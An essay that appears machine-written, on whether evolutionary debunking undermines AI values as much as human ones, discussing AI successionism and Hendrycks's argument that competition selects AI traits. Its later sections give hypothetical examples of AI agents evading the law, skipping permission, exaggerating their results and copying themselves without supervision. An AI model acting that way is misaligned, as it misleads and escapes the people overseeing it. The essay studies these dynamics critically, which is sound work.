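# Does evolutionary debunking discredit AI values as much as human values?

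## What does the argument say, and whom does it answer?

An evolutionary debunking argument is an argument that a belief or value loses its justification because selection produced it without regard to whether it is true. Philosophers have long made such arguments against morality. In the debate over whether AI systems should one day replace humanity, the same reasoning can support the claim that humans have no standing to impose their morality on more capable successors, because that morality is a by-product of evolution. The parity argument is a reply to this claim. If selection discredits human values, it discredits AI values equally, because AI agents also compete for users, computing power and the chance to be copied, and the winners' values will become common among them.

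Natural selection makes inherited traits more common when they help their bearers leave more offspring. Suppose that some parents feel bound to protect their young and others don't, that the feeling runs in families, and that the parents who have it raise more children to adulthood. After enough generations nearly everyone will have the feeling, whether or not parents really have such a duty. The process doesn't need DNA. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues more generally that things spread wherever they can if they tend to cause later things that are similar and share that tendency. His examples include cultural habits, computer viruses that alter their own copies, and novels that influence later novelists. We need some general principle like this to speak of selection among AI agents.

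A moral belief is a belief about what is right, wrong, good, bad or owed, for example that parents ought to care for their children, rather than that most parents do. Values in the broad sense also include dispositions. For example, an AI agent might be disposed to seek computing power at every opportunity without believing anything about whether it should.

A belief is justified when good enough reasons support it, whether or not it is true. Suppose a cook puts flour on a kitchen scale, reads 500 grams and believes it. She then finds that the scale shows 500 grams whatever she puts on it. The flour may still weigh 500 grams, but she no longer has a reason to think so. Philosophers call her discovery an undercutting defeater, meaning information that removes the support for a belief without showing the belief to be false. Evolutionary debunkers argue that the origin of morality undercuts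 moral beliefs in this way, so they can question our reasons for thinking cruelty is wrong without claiming that it is fine.

According to many debunkers, evolution failed to register stance-independent moral truth, as the faulty scale fails to register weight. Such truth holds whatever anyone believes, wants or feels. If the wrongness of torture is a truth of this kind, torture would stay wrong even if every human and every machine approved of it. Many philosophers deny that there are such truths. Some think moral claims are true only relative to the attitudes of a person or a society. Others think that no moral claim is true, or that people who make moral claims are expressing attitudes and describing nothing. The journalist Sigal Samuel sides with the deniers in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), where she writes that value is "always value to someone".

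### Who makes the claim?

Samuel's article also describes "AI successionists", who regard artificial intelligence as humanity's rightful heir. They believe that AIs could become morally superior to humans, and they infer that it is wrong to hold AIs down or align them with human values, even if humanity goes extinct as a result. This is very nearly the view that the parity argument is supposed to answer, but it doesn't appeal to evolution. Successionists who say that AI could be morally better presuppose a moral standard that both humans and AIs can meet or fail, whereas a debunker says that humans have no good reason to trust their moral standards.

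The remark that sounds most like debunking came from Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher who organised a symposium in New York in September 2025 on building a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. According to Vox, he told the audience that they could ask questions that "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes", or they could ask "the cosmic questions". This belittles human morality for its tie to biology. But Faggella based his case for succession on consciousness, suggesting that it may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, that humanity may not be its best carrier, and that AI might spread it much further and create forms of moral value that people can't imagine. This assumes that consciousness is precious, a judgement that came from an evolved human mind like any other human judgement.

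Other well-known statements concern prejudice more than origins. Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) describes a 2015 quarrel in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts an interview in which Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, was asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. He replied that he doesn't think there is "anything sacred about human DNA". Page and Sutton deny that belonging to a particular species earns special treatment. One can agree and still think that human moral beliefs are well founded, since people who object to speciesism towards animals usually base their objection on those beliefs.

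Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the pro-technology movement called effective accelerationism, treats evolution almost as an authority. In a passage quoted in Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Verdon says that the universe favours futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy, and that his movement aims to help this adaptation along. He thinks selection gives its products a kind of legitimacy, whereas a debunker thinks it takes legitimacy away. Verdon's view is also open to a parity reply, because if adaptation legitimates the machines, it legitimated the humans before them, unless coming later counts for something. Kulveit's essay catalogues successionist themes, among them contempt for humanity, the moral status of AI, inevitability and the right of the stronger, but none of the people he quotes argues that morality lacks authority because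 it evolved. Kulveit himself comes closest to debunking when he explains the spread of successionism by the comfort it gives to people who build AI and dread the results, and sets aside whether it is true.

Musk's view has apparently changed since 2015. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres 2026) collects the reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus read the post as a sign that Musk is ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI took Musk to be claiming that humanity has been a bootloader for a successor species. They may be right, but Musk didn't mention morality or where it comes from, and a person can think of humanity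 as a stage on the way to something else without thinking that human moral beliefs lack justification.

The closest match is *Homo sapiens 2.0*, a paper that predates the present debate. Eric Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University, argues in it that humans should build morally superior machines and then bring about their own extinction. In his view, evolution left humans with strong preferences for their kin, their group and mating, and these preferences keep producing abuse, racism and violence that no upbringing will remove. He thinks machines could do better because they would lack an evolutionary past like the human one.

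Dietrich grants that evolution made people moral as well as immoral, and he doesn't think this origin discredits morality. He describes moral growth as seeing that others are beings like oneself and concluding that, since one matters oneself, they matter too. He judges human conduct by that standard, finds it wanting, and derives from morality itself a duty to build replacements. His complaint that evolved creatures behave badly conflicts with the debunker's complaint that they can't tell what behaving badly is, because anyone who fully accepts the debunker's complaint loses the standard by which Dietrich condemns humanity.

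Some views that people call successionism don't involve the claim at all. Scott Alexander, in *Against Against Handover*, distinguishes true successionism, on which AIs take over and kill humans or override their interests, from "handoverism", on which aligned AIs hold positions of control because that serves human interests. Handoverism therefore keeps human values. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, adds a distinction between successors that people build from scratch and successors that are transformed humans, merged with machines or uploaded as software. Uploaded humans would presumably keep their human values and the human history behind them.

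The parity argument answers a claim that is more or less a composite of several views. Faggella disdains morality tied to biology, Dietrich holds that an evolved past counts against humans but not against machines, and successionists in general conclude that humans should stop imposing their values. Someone may well have made the combined claim explicitly. Even if nobody has, it deserves an answer, because a successionist would naturally make it when asked why human objections to being replaced should carry any weight.

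### The argument in steps

Critics of successionism have already asked part of the question. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, replies to Faggella by asking by what standard or authority anyone judges humanity inferior. The parity argument extends this challenge to the standards competing AIs would bring with them, which would face the same problem as the human one. The full argument is a reconstruction from two separate literatures. The idea that an evolved origin discredits values comes from moral philosophy, and the idea that competition selects among AI systems comes from work on AI safety, notably by Dan Hendrycks. "Selected AI values" are the goals and dispositions that are common among AI agents because people or other systems more often copied, deployed or retained the agents that had them.

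1. Natural selection shaped human values without regard to moral truth, and an origin of that kind discredits the values it produces.
2. Selected AI values have an origin of the same kind.
3. Nothing else about selected AI values restores the justification that this origin removes.
4. So selection discredits selected AI values as much as it discredits human values.

A defender of human values can use this argument without believing premise 1, because the successionist relies on that premise and the defender just shows what follows from it. If premise 1 is false, the parity argument no longer proves that anyone's values are discredited, but the successionist's objection to human morality fails too.

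Whether premise 1 is true depends on how the evolutionary origin of a moral belief could count against it. It also matters how many moral beliefs are discredited. Global debunking would discredit all of them, including Faggella's about consciousness and Dietrich's about sympathy. Local debunking would discredit only some, such as beliefs that favour one's own kin, and a successionist might then hope that AI values are not among them. If different selection histories lead to different values, the disagreement might also discredit both sides by itself, whether or not selection favours true beliefs.

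In Premise 2, "selection" may not mean the same thing for human values and AI values. Genes passed through blind variation and differential survival over a very long time, whereas developers train AI systems on purpose and decide which ones to release. In *OK If Kids Grow Up Fast?*, Hanson says that people got most of the values they cherish from culture, not DNA, and that culture now passes values to AI as well. If he is right, human and AI values partly share one history, and neither "natural selection" nor "competition among agents" fully describes it. The premise also covers only AI values that were selected. It would not apply to a machine whose designers deliberately gave it sympathy and which never had to compete with less sympathetic machines, and that is roughly the machine Dietrich wants people to build.

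Most successionists would probably attack premise 3. They could concede that competition shaped the AIs' starting values but reply that a far more intelligent system can examine and correct them. Defenders of human values will say that people examine and correct their values too. The issue is then whether a defence of either set of values also works for the other.

The premises also don't establish the "as much" in step 4. Premise 3 rules out a rescue for AI values but leaves open a rescue for human ones. If something restored only human values, the two sets would not be equally discredited, though that result would not help the successionist. Strict equality therefore requires a matching premise about human values. It also requires that the two origins discredit values to the same degree, which is far from obvious if debunking is partial or uncertain.

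### Three conclusions that people may draw

Suppose that the argument works. It is easy to hear more in it than it contains, because at least three conclusions lie close together.

The argument's most modest conclusion is that the origin of AI values gives humans no reason to defer to them. Deferring to another party's values means letting them determine what should happen because you think they have more authority than your own. The successionist wanted humans to defer to AIs because human morality merely evolved. But if AI values merely won a competition, their origin gives them no more authority than human values have. The conclusion doesn't rule out other reasons for deference. An AI might know more, reason more carefully or treat others better, and those would be reasons to listen to it whatever its history.

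The levelling conclusion is that once human and AI values are both debunked, neither set is better justified than the other. A bolder conclusion builds on this and holds that both sets are arbitrary. A value is arbitrary when someone holds it without a reason that favours it over the alternatives. This is a stronger charge than contingency, which means only that the value could have been different if history had been different. A woman who became a doctor because her village happened to have a good clinic has a contingent career, but she may have excellent reasons to stay in it. To show that selection makes values arbitrary, one has to show that no reasons favour them over the alternatives, or that reasons based on a person's own cares and attachments don't count. Even if both sets were arbitrary, it would still be an open question whether humans may prefer their own.

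The remaining conclusion is that premise 1 is false. Perhaps it is absurd that selection should discredit the values of every creature or machine it shapes, in which case neither human nor AI values are really debunked. Someone who says "the AIs' values evolved too" and expects this to vindicate human morality is reasoning this way. But parity alone can't vindicate either set of values, because the argument may discredit both. Vindication requires independent grounds for thinking that at least some values of selected beings are justified. The central question about partners-in-guilt reasoning is how much an appeal to shared guilt can prove without such grounds.

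Someone who accepts the modest conclusion about deference can also accept either of the other two, or neither, but not both. The case for arbitrariness depends on the claim that selection has discredited the two sets of values, and anyone who accepts the backwards argument must deny that claim.

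## How can the evolutionary origin of a moral belief count against it?

The first premise of the parity argument is that selection discredits the values it produces. Many people will distrust this premise because the origin of a belief usually has no bearing on whether anyone should accept it. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from, without looking at the reasons for it, is the genetic fallacy. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, cites recent speculation that Karl Marx had a painful skin disease that reportedly causes self-loathing. Even if the disease led Marx to his views on alienation, anyone who wants to refute those views must still find a flaw in the reasons he gave.

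Some origins do matter, though. If someone decides whether to believe something by flipping a coin, her belief is unjustified, because nothing connects the way the coin lands with the truth. Kahane calls such a process "off track" and builds a general schema on the idea:

1. Causal premise: process X explains why a person believes p.
2. Epistemic premise: X is off track, meaning that it doesn't track the truth.
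3. Conclusion: the person's belief in p is unjustified.

An off-track process "explains" a belief in the sense the schema requires only if it leaves no room for influences that bear on the belief's truth, such as evidence and good reasoning. Every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this casts no doubt on relativity, because evidence and calculation still strongly influenced his conclusions. Similarly, the schema wouldn't apply to Marx if his disease merely drew his attention to alienation, or if it made him look for reasons and he found good ones.

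Moral beliefs are easier to debunk than theories about alienation because people tend to run out of reasons for them sooner. Someone who is asked why it is wrong to kick a dog will say that it hurts the dog, but if she is then asked why pain is bad, she will probably say that it just is. Philosophers use the word "intuition" for a judgement that seems true without further argument. When an intuition is the only support for a belief, an off-track explanation of the intuition leaves the belief unsupported. A debunker who argues this way hasn't committed the genetic fallacy, because she has examined the reason for the belief and found it bad.

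In the evolutionary version of the schema, we believe a moral claim because of an intuition explained by evolution, which doesn't track moral truth. One of Kahane's examples comes from the psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene. Most people think it is acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push one person in front of it to save the five. Greene suggests that hands-on violence existed for long enough in our past for evolution to give us a strong revulsion against it, whereas killing at a distance is too recent. If so, the difference people feel between the two cases may not be evidence of a moral difference. This is local debunking, and Kahane doubts that anyone can keep it local. The parity argument needs broader debunking anyway, because the successionist wants to set aside human morality as a whole.

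### What a debunked belief loses

The philosopher Richard Joyce has defended debunking on that scale, and Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, regards him as perhaps its leading advocate. Sinclair quotes a thought experiment from Joyce's 2006 book *The Evolution of Morality*. One pill makes people believe that Napoleon won at Waterloo, and another makes them believe that he lost. You have always believed that he lost, and then you discover that someone once slipped you the second pill. Joyce says this discovery should undermine your faith in the belief. Like the cook's discovery about her scale, it is an undercutting defeater. Napoleon did lose, but you aren't justified in being confident of that until you check a history book.

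The same point can be put in numbers. Imagine a hundred moral claims of which twenty are true, so that before you consult your intuitions you should give each claim a probability of 0.2. Suppose that a true claim has a 0.9 chance of seeming right to you and a false claim has a 0.1 chance. On average, eighteen of the true claims will seem right, and so will eight of the eighty false ones. If a claim seems right, then, the probability that it is true is

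(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69.

The intuition is good evidence, and it has more than tripled your confidence. Now suppose you learn that selection gives people the intuition with probability 0.9 whether the claim is true or false. Eighteen true claims will still seem right, but so will seventy-two false ones, and the calculation becomes

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.2.

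Your confidence should return to where it started, because you have lost a reason for the claim without gaining one against it. The intuition would count against the claim only if it were more likely to appear when the claim was false than when it was true. If it had a 0.1 chance of appearing when the claim was true and a 0.9 chance when it was false, the claim's probability would drop to about 0.03. But debunkers claim only that selection is indifferent to moral truth, and an indifferent process isn't wrong often enough for its intuitions to count against the claims they support.

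The strength of the selection doesn't matter either. If selection produced the intuition with probability 0.3 in both cases, the answer would still be 0.2, because the two probabilities affect it only through their ratio. Kahane quotes Derek Parfit making a similar point. Parfit says that if evolution explains an attitude everyone shares, "we would all have this attitude even if it was not justified", so its popularity is no evidence that it is justified.

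The example favours morality because I stipulated the starting value of 0.2, whereas a real person has to get it from her other reasons for thinking the claim true. If those reasons are further intuitions with the same origin, she must discount them too, and it is unclear what she would have left. The example also assumes that selection would have produced the intuition equally often whether the claim is true or false. The debunker needs an argument for this, because someone who thinks that evolution made us good judges of right and wrong will reject the second pair of probabilities.

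### Street's dilemma

*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) presents an evolutionary argument against realism, the view that there are stance-independent truths about what is good, what is right and what we have reason to do. The argument begins with the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value. People nearly everywhere think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return a kindness. A creature that saw danger to its life as a reason for doing something would be likely to die early and leave few descendants to share its outlook.

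Street thinks that selection worked mainly on older, wordless tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, and that nobody inherits a finished moral judgement. Humans later acquired language and reflection, and much of what they concluded followed those tendencies. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel that circumstances demanded killing another male's offspring, females might not hold it against them, and our considered morality would presumably differ too. Street allows that culture and reflection also shaped our values, and she calls the details of her evolutionary story speculative. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* disputes whether such stories are credible at all.

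If the story is roughly right, the realist has to say how selection relates to the independent truths. If she says there is no relation, then relying on our evolved values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck, and our values would need extraordinary luck to match the truths because there are a huge number of possible values. She must then conclude that most of our value judgements are probably mistaken.

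A moral realist may reply that people can correct for evolution's influence, since they have spent thousands of years thinking about their values, arguing over them and rejecting some. Street agrees that reflection has changed a great deal, but she points out that we can only test a value judgement against other value judgements, together with the ordinary facts. If selection contaminated all the value judgements we started with, it also contaminated the ones we use to reflect. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that greater intelligence will correct a set of values, because a more intelligent reasoner still has to start from some judgement about what matters.

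Suppose instead that the realist says there is a relation. The natural suggestion is that ancestors who grasped the truth about values had more surviving children, as did ancestors who could see well. Street calls this the tracking account. It is a hypothesis about evolution, so it has to be compared with other hypotheses, and she thinks what she calls the adaptive link account is better. On that account, a value judgement works somewhat like the reflex that pulls a hand off a hot surface, by connecting a situation with a useful response. Ancestors who judged that they should care for their children left more descendants simply because they cared for them.

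The adaptive link account makes fewer assumptions, since it doesn't refer to independent moral truths. It is also clearer. Noticing a fire or a predator helps us avoid being burned or eaten, but an independent moral truth poses no such danger, so the realist has to explain why noticing one would help. The account also explains cases that its rival handles poorly. Humans have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Few realists would say that we have this tendency because outsiders really deserve worse treatment, but it is easy to see how favouring relatives and likely helpers could have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

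Some realists think that goodness just is some natural property, in the way that water is H2O. This gives them a further reply to debunking, since our ancestors might have gained from detecting that property. Street answers that this only postpones the difficulty, because the realist still has to explain how we came to be right about which natural property goodness is. Street herself gives up stance-independent truth rather than accept the sceptical result.

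### Explaining moral beliefs without moral facts

Joyce's argument is shorter. In the passages that Sinclair quotes, he says that we have a confirmed theory with which we can explain where our moral judgements come from without claiming or assuming that any of them are true. He holds that humans acquired the capacity for moral judgement because it encouraged cooperation. He infers that the process that produced our moral beliefs was independent of their truth, so we have no grounds for thinking them true or false.

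Not every evolutionary explanation of a belief counts against it. Sinclair compares moral judgements with judgements about boulders. Recognising boulders helped our ancestors partly because there were boulders they could walk into, so the explanation has to mention the boulders. Adams (2007), in *Review of Richard Joyce, The Evolution of Morality*, reports a similar contrast with mathematics. If three wolves enter a cave and two come out, believing that one is still inside is useful because it is true. Moral beliefs, however, could have held a group together even if nothing was right or wrong.

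Joyce's argument has two gaps. The first is that evolution may explain why humans have moral concepts without explaining why a particular person thinks, say, eating meat is wrong. Joyce answers by imagining a second pill, which makes people form beliefs about Napoleon, while random triggers in their surroundings determine which ones. Those beliefs would still be suspect, but only if the triggers have nothing to do with Napoleon. To debunk all moral beliefs, Joyce therefore needs to show that upbringing, culture and reflection are as unrelated to moral truth as evolution was.

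The second gap is more serious. Being able to explain a belief without mentioning its truth doesn't show that the belief is unjustified. Sinclair points out that he is justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise doesn't help explain why he believes it today. He also imagines someone whose belief that the water in her pipes has frozen is explained by the fact that the H2O in them has frozen. This explanation doesn't use the word "water", but her belief still responds to water. The wrongness of an act of torture may depend in a comparable way on the agony it causes. If so, a belief that responds to the agony also responds to the wrongness, even if the explanation mentions only agony. Third-factor replies rely on a related possibility.

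### Koon's repair

Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, accepts that Joyce relies on a principle most philosophers reject and that Street never makes hers clear. Koon replaces both with a principle about evidence of one's own unreliability. Slightly simplified, the argument runs as follows:

1. We have good reason to think that selection favoured our moral sense mainly for functions other than producing true moral beliefs.
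2. If moral truth is stance-independent, this history makes it likely, on the independent evidence, that our moral sense is unreliable, unless we can check it with some other faculty that is free of similar doubts.
3. We have no such faculty.
4. If the independent evidence suggests on balance that our moral sense is unreliable, our moral beliefs lose their justification.
5. So if moral truth is stance-independent, our moral beliefs lose their justification.

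Under premise 4, a belief loses its justification only when there is positive evidence that something is wrong. This argument therefore doesn't threaten Sinclair's belief about the sunrise, because nothing suggests that people are bad at predicting sunrises. It doesn't threaten beliefs based on vision either, even though nobody can prove that eyesight is reliable without trusting some of the senses.

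Premise 3 corresponds to the missing history book in Joyce's example. Koon compares morality with reading. Writing is too recent for natural selection to have given us a faculty for reading, but we can easily check that we read correctly by writing a note, handing it to a friend and listening to what she says it means. Koon sees no similar check for basic moral beliefs, since no experiment could confirm that cruelty is wrong.

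"Independent" evidence means evidence that doesn't come from the faculty whose reliability is in doubt. In one of Koon's examples, a colleague tells Alex that she has put a drug in his coffee, and that half of the people who take it see imaginary geese. On the way home he sees three geese in a field. He reasons that he is really seeing geese, so he can't be hallucinating. This reasoning is obviously bad, even if the drug hasn't affected him and the geese are real. Koon thinks that a realist argues like Alex when she says that our moral sense must be reliable because it leads us to believe, correctly, that torture is wrong.

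The philosopher Katia Vavova objects that if the debunker forbids us to assume anything about morality, we cannot tell that our moral beliefs are probably mistaken. We would seem to need at least a rough idea of the truth to see that evolution led us away from it. Koon answers with a story about Pete, whom a physicist hands a black box that supposedly detects "morphic resonance fields", which Pete has never heard of. The box clicks now and then, and Pete believes that it is detecting these fields until he learns that the manufacturer built it as a metronome and threw it out as defective. Pete should then stop trusting the clicks, even though he still has no idea what a morphic resonance field is.

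Koon argues that things made or selected for one task are usually useless for most others. A heart pumps blood well but cannot do arithmetic. So if all we know about a faculty is that it evolved to promote cooperation, we should expect it to be bad at detecting stance-independent moral truths. A realist will object, and most people would agree, that cooperation and morality are more closely related than pumping blood and arithmetic. Koon replies that we think so only because our moral sense links the two, and our moral sense is the faculty whose reliability is in question.

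I find this reply convincing if and only if the ban on using suspect evidence is right, and Koon admits that the ban is the least secure part of the argument. Some philosophers, such as Thomas Kelly, think we should weigh all our evidence together, including evidence from the faculty under suspicion. On that view, a very strong conviction that torture is wrong might still be justified after we learn where it came from.

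### Does any of this depend on being human?

Kahane's general schema mentions a believer, a belief and a process, none of which has to be biological. Kahane thinks the evolutionary version also commits the debunker to innate dispositions that push people towards certain judgements. Innateness presumably matters because the disposition was there before anyone had considered reasons for it. An AI agent whose dispositions were copied from an earlier model would be in much the same position. The argument does not require the disposition to have been useful. Kahane notes that a trait that spread through random genetic drift would be even more open to debunking, since its history would look still more like a coin flip.

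Most of the biology in Street's paper is evidence for her first premise, and she says the dilemma is "not distinctly Darwinian". Any causal influence on our values can take the place of natural selection if it meets two conditions. It must be extensive enough that scepticism would follow if it distorted our judgements, and its effects must have a better scientific explanation than that it tracked the truth.

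Suppose that companies keep the AI agents that finish jobs cheaply and delete the rest, and that after many rounds most of the surviving agents judge that finishing a job matters more than asking permission. We can explain why this judgement is common by the fact that agents that stop to ask cost more, without assuming that the judgement is true. So Street's second condition holds here. Whether the first holds depends on how much of the agents' outlook this selection produced. If most of it came from another source, such as human writing, a debunker would have to show that this source doesn't track moral truth either, just as Joyce has to deal with upbringing and culture.

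Joyce's reasoning can be transferred to machines, although his story about early humans and their need to cooperate would have to change. The pill has nothing to do with evolution, and Sinclair notes that sociological explanations of moral beliefs could replace evolutionary ones. Sterelny and Fraser compare the idea that moral facts are redundant in explaining moral beliefs with work Gilbert Harman published in 1977, long before Street and Joyce wrote. A debunker of AI values needs a good explanation of the agents' judgements that leaves out moral truth.

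The epistemic premise needs separate support in each case, because a process can track the truth about one subject and not about another. Selection can track truth, as it apparently did in giving us decent eyesight. A competition that kept only agents with true moral beliefs would track moral truth, provided that whoever ran it could recognise those beliefs. But a successionist who has debunked human morality can't rely on human judges to recognise them.

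Koon's version transfers to AI with the fewest changes. Koon explicitly extends the principle about functions to scientific instruments and other artefacts, and Pete's metronome is already a machine designed for another purpose. *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon 2024) adds cases in which evolution plays no part, including one where aliens implant our moral instincts at birth to make us obedient. It also distinguishes beliefs whose source had some aim other than truth from beliefs whose source was random and could easily have produced different ones. The random kind leads to a separate argument from contingency.

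To apply the argument to AI agents, we replace "our moral sense" with whatever produces an agent's moral judgements. Premise 1 then becomes the claim that competition favoured this source of judgements mainly for something other than getting morality right, such as pleasing customers. Premise 3 becomes the claim that nothing free of similar doubts can check it. If humans and machines both have a suspect history, they can't provide the check that Koon asks for by agreeing with each other.

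Koon allows that the argument may not work if moral beliefs came from a general-purpose mechanism for processing information and selection had never shaped them. A successionist might say that advanced AI is such a mechanism. But then the parity argument would no longer cover the AI's values. Street's point about reflection would also apply again, since a general-purpose reasoner has to get its first judgements about what matters from somewhere.

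All these arguments are about beliefs, so they don't apply to an agent's bare disposition to seek computing power. Like a plant's tendency to grow towards the light, that disposition has no moral justification to undermine. But it doesn't give anyone a reason to defer to the agent either. A successionist who wants humans to give way to such an agent has to claim that its goals are worth pursuing. That claim is a moral belief, and for now the people who hold it are humans with the usual evolutionary history.

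## Were human values and AI values shaped by selection in the same sense?

The parity argument depends on selection having produced both human values and AI values without regard to whether they were right. The two histories can differ in other ways, such as how fast selection worked and the material it worked on. Anyone who wants to defend either set of values can try to show that selection had little to do with producing them.

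### How much of human morality did natural selection produce?

Joyce thinks evolution gave humans the capacity to make moral judgements, while Street thinks it shaped what they judge to be right and good. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on both claims.

According to Joyce, moral conviction evolved because it stopped people from giving in to short-term temptation when cooperation would benefit them later. But people face the same temptation when they ought to be building a shelter or storing food for the winter. If selection produced moral conviction to keep people cooperating, the same reasoning suggests that it also produced convictions about prudence and about what the evidence supports. This is a problem for Joyce, because if evolution debunked our beliefs about what counts as good evidence, it would also debunk the science his argument relies on.

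The psychological evidence for a moral sense is also weaker than it once looked. Joyce relies on the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel, who found that American children of about three already distinguish moral rules, which hold whatever a teacher says, from conventions, which depend on someone's authority. Later researchers found that people in different countries draw this line in different places. Indians moralised many rules about food, sex and clothing that Americans regarded as conventions, and in some studies children grasped the distinction only in their late teens. A capacity that varies this much with culture doesn't look much like a single inherited faculty. Brain-scan studies have also found no region active in all moral judgements and in no others, but this is the weakest evidence against a moral sense, since selection could have put several existing mechanisms to a new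 use.

Attitudes to slavery, women's standing and gay rights have changed within centuries or even decades, far too fast for genetic evolution, which is a problem for Street's hypothesis. Her examples of widespread values also look hand-picked. Many people believe that racism is deplorable and that we should protect future generations, but it is hard to see how these beliefs helped anyone's ancestors to reproduce. Hardly anyone believes that one may kill one's stepchildren, although that belief might well have helped.

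Even love of family is less straightforward than it seems. Biologists explain sacrifice for relatives by kin selection, and the central condition, called Hamilton's rule, is

rB − C > 0,

where r is the degree of genetic relatedness, B is the benefit to the relative and C is the cost to the one who helps. For a parent and child r is one half, so a tendency to make sacrifices for one's child spreads only if the child gains more than twice what the parent loses. When the child gains less than that, the theory predicts conflict between them. It is also a theory of behaviour, and a parent could behave as it predicts without believing that she ought to.

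Street can reply that selection only had to shape some basic tendencies, and that culture and reflection then led people far from them, which is compatible with rapid moral change. But attributing more to culture leaves her less to attribute to natural selection, and most of the scientists and philosophers who work on the question think culture did the most to determine the content of moral norms.

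A debunker could appeal instead to cultural evolution, in which people copy beliefs and customs from parents, peers and role models, and some customs spread further than others. It is less obvious that this process was unaffected by moral truth, since people who learn from others can notice inconsistencies and ask for reasons. The philosopher Michael Huemer has also argued that people who are good at finding the truth tend to gain influence and pass on what they have found. This may be too hopeful, since influential people also pass on beliefs that suit them. Either way, appealing to cultural evolution would make the human history more like the AI one. Cultural values spread by copying, they pass between people who aren't related, and people partly choose which ones to keep. The same is true of the dispositions of AI systems.

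### Hendrycks's case for selection among AIs

The best-known argument that selection will shape AI is in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). It uses evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others.

Hendrycks thinks AI agents will easily meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies and armies will want many agents with different goals and skills. Developers build new versions out of old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse the designs and datasets that worked before. Customers will adopt cheaper or more accurate agents more often, and competitors will copy those agents.

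In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their agents not to break the law, and less responsible companies tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. An agent with the looser rule has every option that a law-abiding agent has and a few more, so it will generally do better and its design will spread, even if nobody wants lawless AI. Hendrycks calls such traits "selfish", meaning that they help an agent's information spread at the expense of others. A trait can be selfish in this sense without any selfish intention, as when a liver fluke hijacks an ant.

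He also points out that an agent may spread because it merely appears useful. Suppose that 1 per cent of a population of agents are disposed to exaggerate how well their work went, and that customers, who can't easily check, copy these agents 10 per cent more often than the others in each generation. If the share of exaggerators is now p, in the next generation it will be

1.1p / (1.1p + (1 − p)).

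The exaggerators start at odds of 1 to 99, and each generation multiplies those odds by 1.1. They first exceed half the population after 49 generations, when the odds have multiplied by about 107, and they make up more than 99 per cent of it after a hundred. Reaching half takes about four years if developers release a new generation every month, or about two days if agents copy themselves every hour.

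The calculation doesn't depend on whether exaggeration is wrong. A disposition to scrupulous honesty would spread at the same rate if it had the same advantage. But the 10 per cent advantage could come from people copying a disposition because they recognise that it is good. We therefore can't tell from the calculation alone whether the process is off track, because that depends on who or what does the selecting.

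### Blind selection and breeding

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that these conditions are minimal, and that a process can meet them while being only marginally Darwinian. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who compares evolving populations along several dimensions, including how faithfully individuals are copied, how smoothly success changes with small changes in a trait, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck.

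AI development differs from typical biological evolution in several ways. Animals inherit mostly from their parents, but AI companies constantly borrow ideas from each other, so the lineages of AI systems mix. Biological evolution mostly proceeds by small variations, whereas engineers can make a large change in one step because they have some idea what it will do. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that people with foresight choose which AI systems to develop and release.

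Boudry and Friederich's model for this is dog breeding. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they leave, but breeders have made most of them meek and friendly by refusing to breed from the ones that bite. Biologists usually call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and by that standard Boudry and Friederich regard AI systems as domesticated so far. The traits of a domesticated population depend on what the breeder wants, so they aren't necessarily safe, since people also breed fighting dogs and armies will want lethal machines. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry 2025), an essay for a wider audience, adds that not even hostile governments would want AIs that might turn against their makers.

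Hendrycks had anticipated this objection. He doubts that developers are free to choose which traits to select, because a company that selects against a profitable trait will lose to one that doesn't. He thinks that if developers select whatever keeps them competitive, then "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition because customers and regulators insisted on it. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and engineers understand it less well. They also agree with Hendrycks that if AIs "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision, selection could well make them selfish and dangerous.

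The parity argument requires that AI values were selected without regard to whether they were right, so it can succeed even if the two sides never agree on whether competition will produce selfish AIs. Deliberate breeding can meet this requirement as well as natural selection can. Spaniels are gentle because people like gentle spaniels. Similarly, if an AI is obliging because customers like obliging AIs, its selectors have foresight and preferences, but they haven't selected for moral truth.

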